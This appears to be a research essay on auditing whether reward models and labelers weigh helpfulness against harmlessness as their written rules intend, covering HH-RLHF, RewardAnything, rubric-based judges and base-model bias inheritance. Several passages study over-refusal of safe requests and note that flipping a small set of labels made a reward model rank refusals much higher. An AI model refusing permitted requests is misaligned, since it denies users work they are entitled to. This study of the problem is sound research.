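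In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the labelers' order of priority fits Anthropic's instructions. Rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked low. The reward models trained on these labels had a similar order. The labels do not follow a strict order, because no principle prevailed in every conflict.

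### What the discretion measures miss

Labelers never received the 21 principles, so the study provides direct evidence of how closely the reward models follow the labels, but only indirect evidence of how closely the labels follow the instructions. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where labelers judged helpfulness and safety separately, their helpfulness choices went against the agreed principles 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 14.0 percent for their safety choices. Buyl and colleagues count these conflicts as arbitrariness, but the helpfulness instructions told labelers to ignore harm, so a labeler could get a high arbitrariness score by following the instructions.

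GPT-4o's judgments also affect every result. When GPT-4o judged overall quality, it went against the agreed principles less than 1 percent of the time, because Buyl and colleagues were comparing it with its own earlier judgments. When human labelers disagree with the principles, GPT-4o's judgment may be the one that is wrong.

Comparing orders also leaves out how strong the priorities are. Suppose labelers side with "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" in 80 of 100 conflicts, and a reward model does so in 55. If these were the only principles, the difference between the two principles' weights would be 1.39 for the labelers and 0.20 for the model. Both rank "reject cruelty" first, so the measured difference in order is zero, even though the model favors it much less strongly. If labelers had sided with it in 51 cases and the model in 49, the orders would be opposite, even though both favored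 it almost equally often. A small difference in order is therefore good evidence that broad priorities match, but not that the switching point does.

Conflicts also occurred in only 15 to 20 percent of response pairs. Some principles never conflicted with each other, so their relative order depends entirely on their conflicts with other principles.

Buyl and colleagues also used their reward models to train assistants. On HH-RLHF, a Llama-3 8B assistant's order of priority differed from the labelers' on 69.0 percent of pairs before reinforcement learning and 71.2 percent afterwards. Training did not bring the assistant closer to the labelers' order, even though the reward model's order was fairly close to theirs. If this is typical, an assistant's behaviour is weak evidence about its reward model, which further weakens the inference about InstructGPT.

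However, the researchers asked the assistant which of two responses was better and did not analyse the responses it wrote. On HH-RLHF, it chose against the agreed principles about two-thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. It may simply have been bad at comparing responses in this format.

### When the reward model takes the rule as input

An auditor can change the written rule for some reward models without retraining them. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built one such model from Qwen3-8B, a general language model. It takes a principle in ordinary language, a prompt and a list of responses. It writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses according to the principle.

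A model trained on 150 principles and tested on 50 others ranked 81.9 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 67.4 percent for a version that had no principles in training or testing. This shows that principles help, but not how much of the gain comes from including their text during scoring, because the two versions were also trained differently.

Another of their experiments kept the model and the responses the same and changed only the written principle. It used the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response is longer or more elaborate than the right one. RewardAnything was right 82.5 percent of the time when told to consider only accuracy, and 81.6 percent when accuracy came first and length was a tie-breaker. Its accuracy was notably lower when the principle gave length and accuracy equal weight, so the stated priority did change the ranking.

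This is direct evidence of rule-following, but it concerns the trade-off between accuracy and length, not the one between helpfulness and harmlessness. Yu and colleagues came closer to the latter when they used RewardAnything to train an assistant under a detailed safety principle, which required it to refuse harmful requests gently, offer alternatives and avoid refusing safe requests. On XSTest, the trained assistant refused slightly fewer safe requests than the original model, still refused most unsafe ones, and gave more constructive refusals.

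They tried only one version of the safety principle, though. To show that its order of priority caused the result, they would need to train a second assistant with the order reversed. They did train another assistant with a Skywork reward model, but the two reward models differ in much more than the rule they follow.

Yu and colleagues describe a principle for RM-Bench that put factual accuracy above style and length, and they mention no instruction about harm. RewardAnything was still right on 90.2 percent of comparisons across the whole safety section, and the original Qwen3-8B was right on 84.4 percent with the same principle. Both models probably fell back on preferences from their earlier training. The safety score combines harmful and harmless requests, so it does not show whether those preferences favor helpfulness or harmlessness.

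### Why a rubric can hide the judge's own priority

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 models acting as judges a separate rubric (a set of criteria to apply) for each subset of RewardBench. They showed the judges every pair of responses in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first response would not affect the score. The table gives the percentage of safety pairs each judge got right.

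| Judge | No rubric | Reasoning before the verdict | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.2 | 87.7 | 95.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 71.6 | 71.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.8 | 48.1 | 44.0 |

For the two larger judges, a rubric improved accuracy much more than reasoning did. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that safety judgments depend on specific policies, which a rubric can spell out. The rubric also helped the 4B judge more than seven worked examples did. The examples raised its accuracy to 91.7 percent and took about six times as much computation.

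The smallest judge got worse, perhaps because it handled the longer input poorly. The share of its verdicts in the wrong format rose from 2.8 to 5.8 percent, which could account for most of the drop if these verdicts counted as errors.

The safety rubrics define a correct refusal, penalise responses that amplify harmful content, and discourage refusals of safe requests. But because each subset has its own rubric, a judge can receive different criteria for should-refuse and should-respond pairs. If the rubric specifies the right behaviour for its subset, the judge no longer has to assess whether the request is harmful or how much harm matters.

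Two imaginary judges can't recognise harmful requests at all. Judge A always scores the answer 1 point above the refusal, and Judge B does the reverse. A rubric adds 3 points to whichever kind of response it describes as correct.

| Judge | Refusal's margin, no rubric | With should-refuse rubric | With should-respond rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| B | +1 | +4 | −2 |

Without a rubric, Judge A gets all the should-respond pairs right and all the should-refuse pairs wrong, while Judge B does the opposite. With the rubrics, both get every pair right. These perfect scores show that both judges follow instructions, but not that they have opposite priorities or that neither recognises harm.

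To find a judge's own priority, an auditor should first have it score the pairs without a rubric, then with one general rubric for all the pairs, such as an instruction to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. With the general rubric, the judge has to identify the harmful requests itself. Finally, the auditor can swap the two specific rubrics. If the judge prefers refusals whenever the rubric calls for them, even for harmless requests, the rubric is overriding the judge's own priority. If the judge's ranking hardly changes, its earlier success probably did not come from the rubric.

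### Do vague instructions explain the mismatches?

Vague instructions may be one reason a reward model departs from its written rule, and the arbitrariness scores offer some support for this. Labelers went against the agreed principles 28.9 percent of the time in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, where Anthropic mostly let them interpret the terms themselves. The figure for overall preferences was 14.4 percent in PKU-SafeRLHF, where workers had specific categories of harm.

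But the two datasets also contain different responses. Many HH-RLHF workers had to choose between two bad responses, which makes disagreement more likely under any instructions. A fair test would give the same pairs to two groups of labelers, one with vague instructions and one with detailed ones.

Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on RewardAnything instead of people. Telling the model to prefer accurate and detailed responses could give worse results than just telling it to prefer good ones. The model was most accurate when the principle also included rules for choosing between the goals. They conclude that listing several goals without explaining how to balance them can be worse than giving a vague instruction. If that also holds for people, asking labelers to reward "helpful and harmless" responses could cause similar confusion.

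Part of this result has a simpler explanation. In the hard RM-Bench comparisons, the wrong response is often the more detailed one, so a principle that favors detail makes the model more likely to choose wrongly. The problem may be that particular principle rather than the missing order of priority.

### Can disagreement among labelers reverse a priority?

Disagreement usually makes a priority look weaker without reversing it. OpenAI's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. Suppose each labeler independently follows the written rule with the same probability q on every pair. Two labelers agree if both follow the rule or both depart from it, so

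$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.726,$$

which gives q ≈ 0.84. The best-fitting margin is then ln(0.84/0.16), or about 1.6 in favour of the response that the rule puts first. Disagreement stops the margin from growing larger, but the right response still wins.

The ranking would reverse only if more than half the labels for some kind of conflict went against the rule. That could happen even when overall agreement is high, because 72.6 percent is an average over all kinds of tasks and sensitive requests were rare. An auditor should therefore measure agreement separately on pairs where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

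OpenAI also found that labelers who had not produced training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers. This suggests that the model was not just fitted to the tastes of a small team. But the result is weak evidence about conflicts between help and harm, which made up only a small part of the comparison.

### The strongest evidence points to the training data

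Changing the preference data while keeping the starting model the same has had large effects on reward models. Tanwar and Atanasova produced opposite leanings by training on either helpfulness pairs or harmlessness pairs. Movva and colleagues made a reward model rank refusals much higher by flipping 1,000 LMArena labels.

The second experiment is better evidence that the labels themselves matter, because it flips the labels and leaves the prompts and responses unchanged. Anthropic's two sets of pairs differ in their prompts and labeling instructions as well as their labels, so any of these could explain the opposite leanings.

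The recovered rules can differ from the written instructions even when labelers followed those instructions. This can happen when a developer later combines labels collected for different purposes and expects the reward model to follow one rule.

### What reward models inherit from the base model

A reward model can also keep preferences from its base model, the language model it was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word or word fragment in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer.

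They then used a word list from psychology to compare two groups of values. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success" and "skills", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "friends". Across 27 positive versions of the question, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing ever, as it should if these are real preferences.

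The base language models had the same tendencies as the reward models built from them, even before any reward training. To check that the base model was the cause, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models narrowed early in training but did not close, and it stopped changing about a third of the way through.

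More training data narrowed the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In their experiments with up to 106,000 preference pairs, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove that difference, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from both at that point. Two other reward models differed strikingly even after training on more than 630,000 pairs, though their developers had used a method that deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities.

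This is strong evidence that base models affect reward models, but the study did not compare refusals with answers. Christian and colleagues write that RLHF is effective at teaching models to avoid harmful content, which would suggest a smaller inherited effect on refusals, but they did not test that claim. One-word answers to questions about values are also very different from full responses to dangerous requests.

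RewardBench 2 found a ten-point gap in safety scores between the best reward models built on Llama and on Qwen. This gap is more relevant, although the Llama model may just have scored refusals higher.

The number of pairs in which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict probably matters more than the total number of pairs. A dataset of 100,000 pairs might contain only a few thousand such conflicts. The base model's tendencies could then persist in the cases an auditor cares about, even if the reward model has learned the labelers' preferences on everything else.

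Researchers could test this by adapting Christian and colleagues' experiment. They would train reward models from two base models on the same pairs, vary how many of those pairs put helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict, and measure sensitivity and leaning throughout training. If the leanings start far apart and converge only when the data contains many conflicts, the base model has been determining the leaning where the labels provide too little evidence. If the leanings stay apart even with many conflicts, a clearer written rule or more consistent labelers would not be enough to fix the mismatch.
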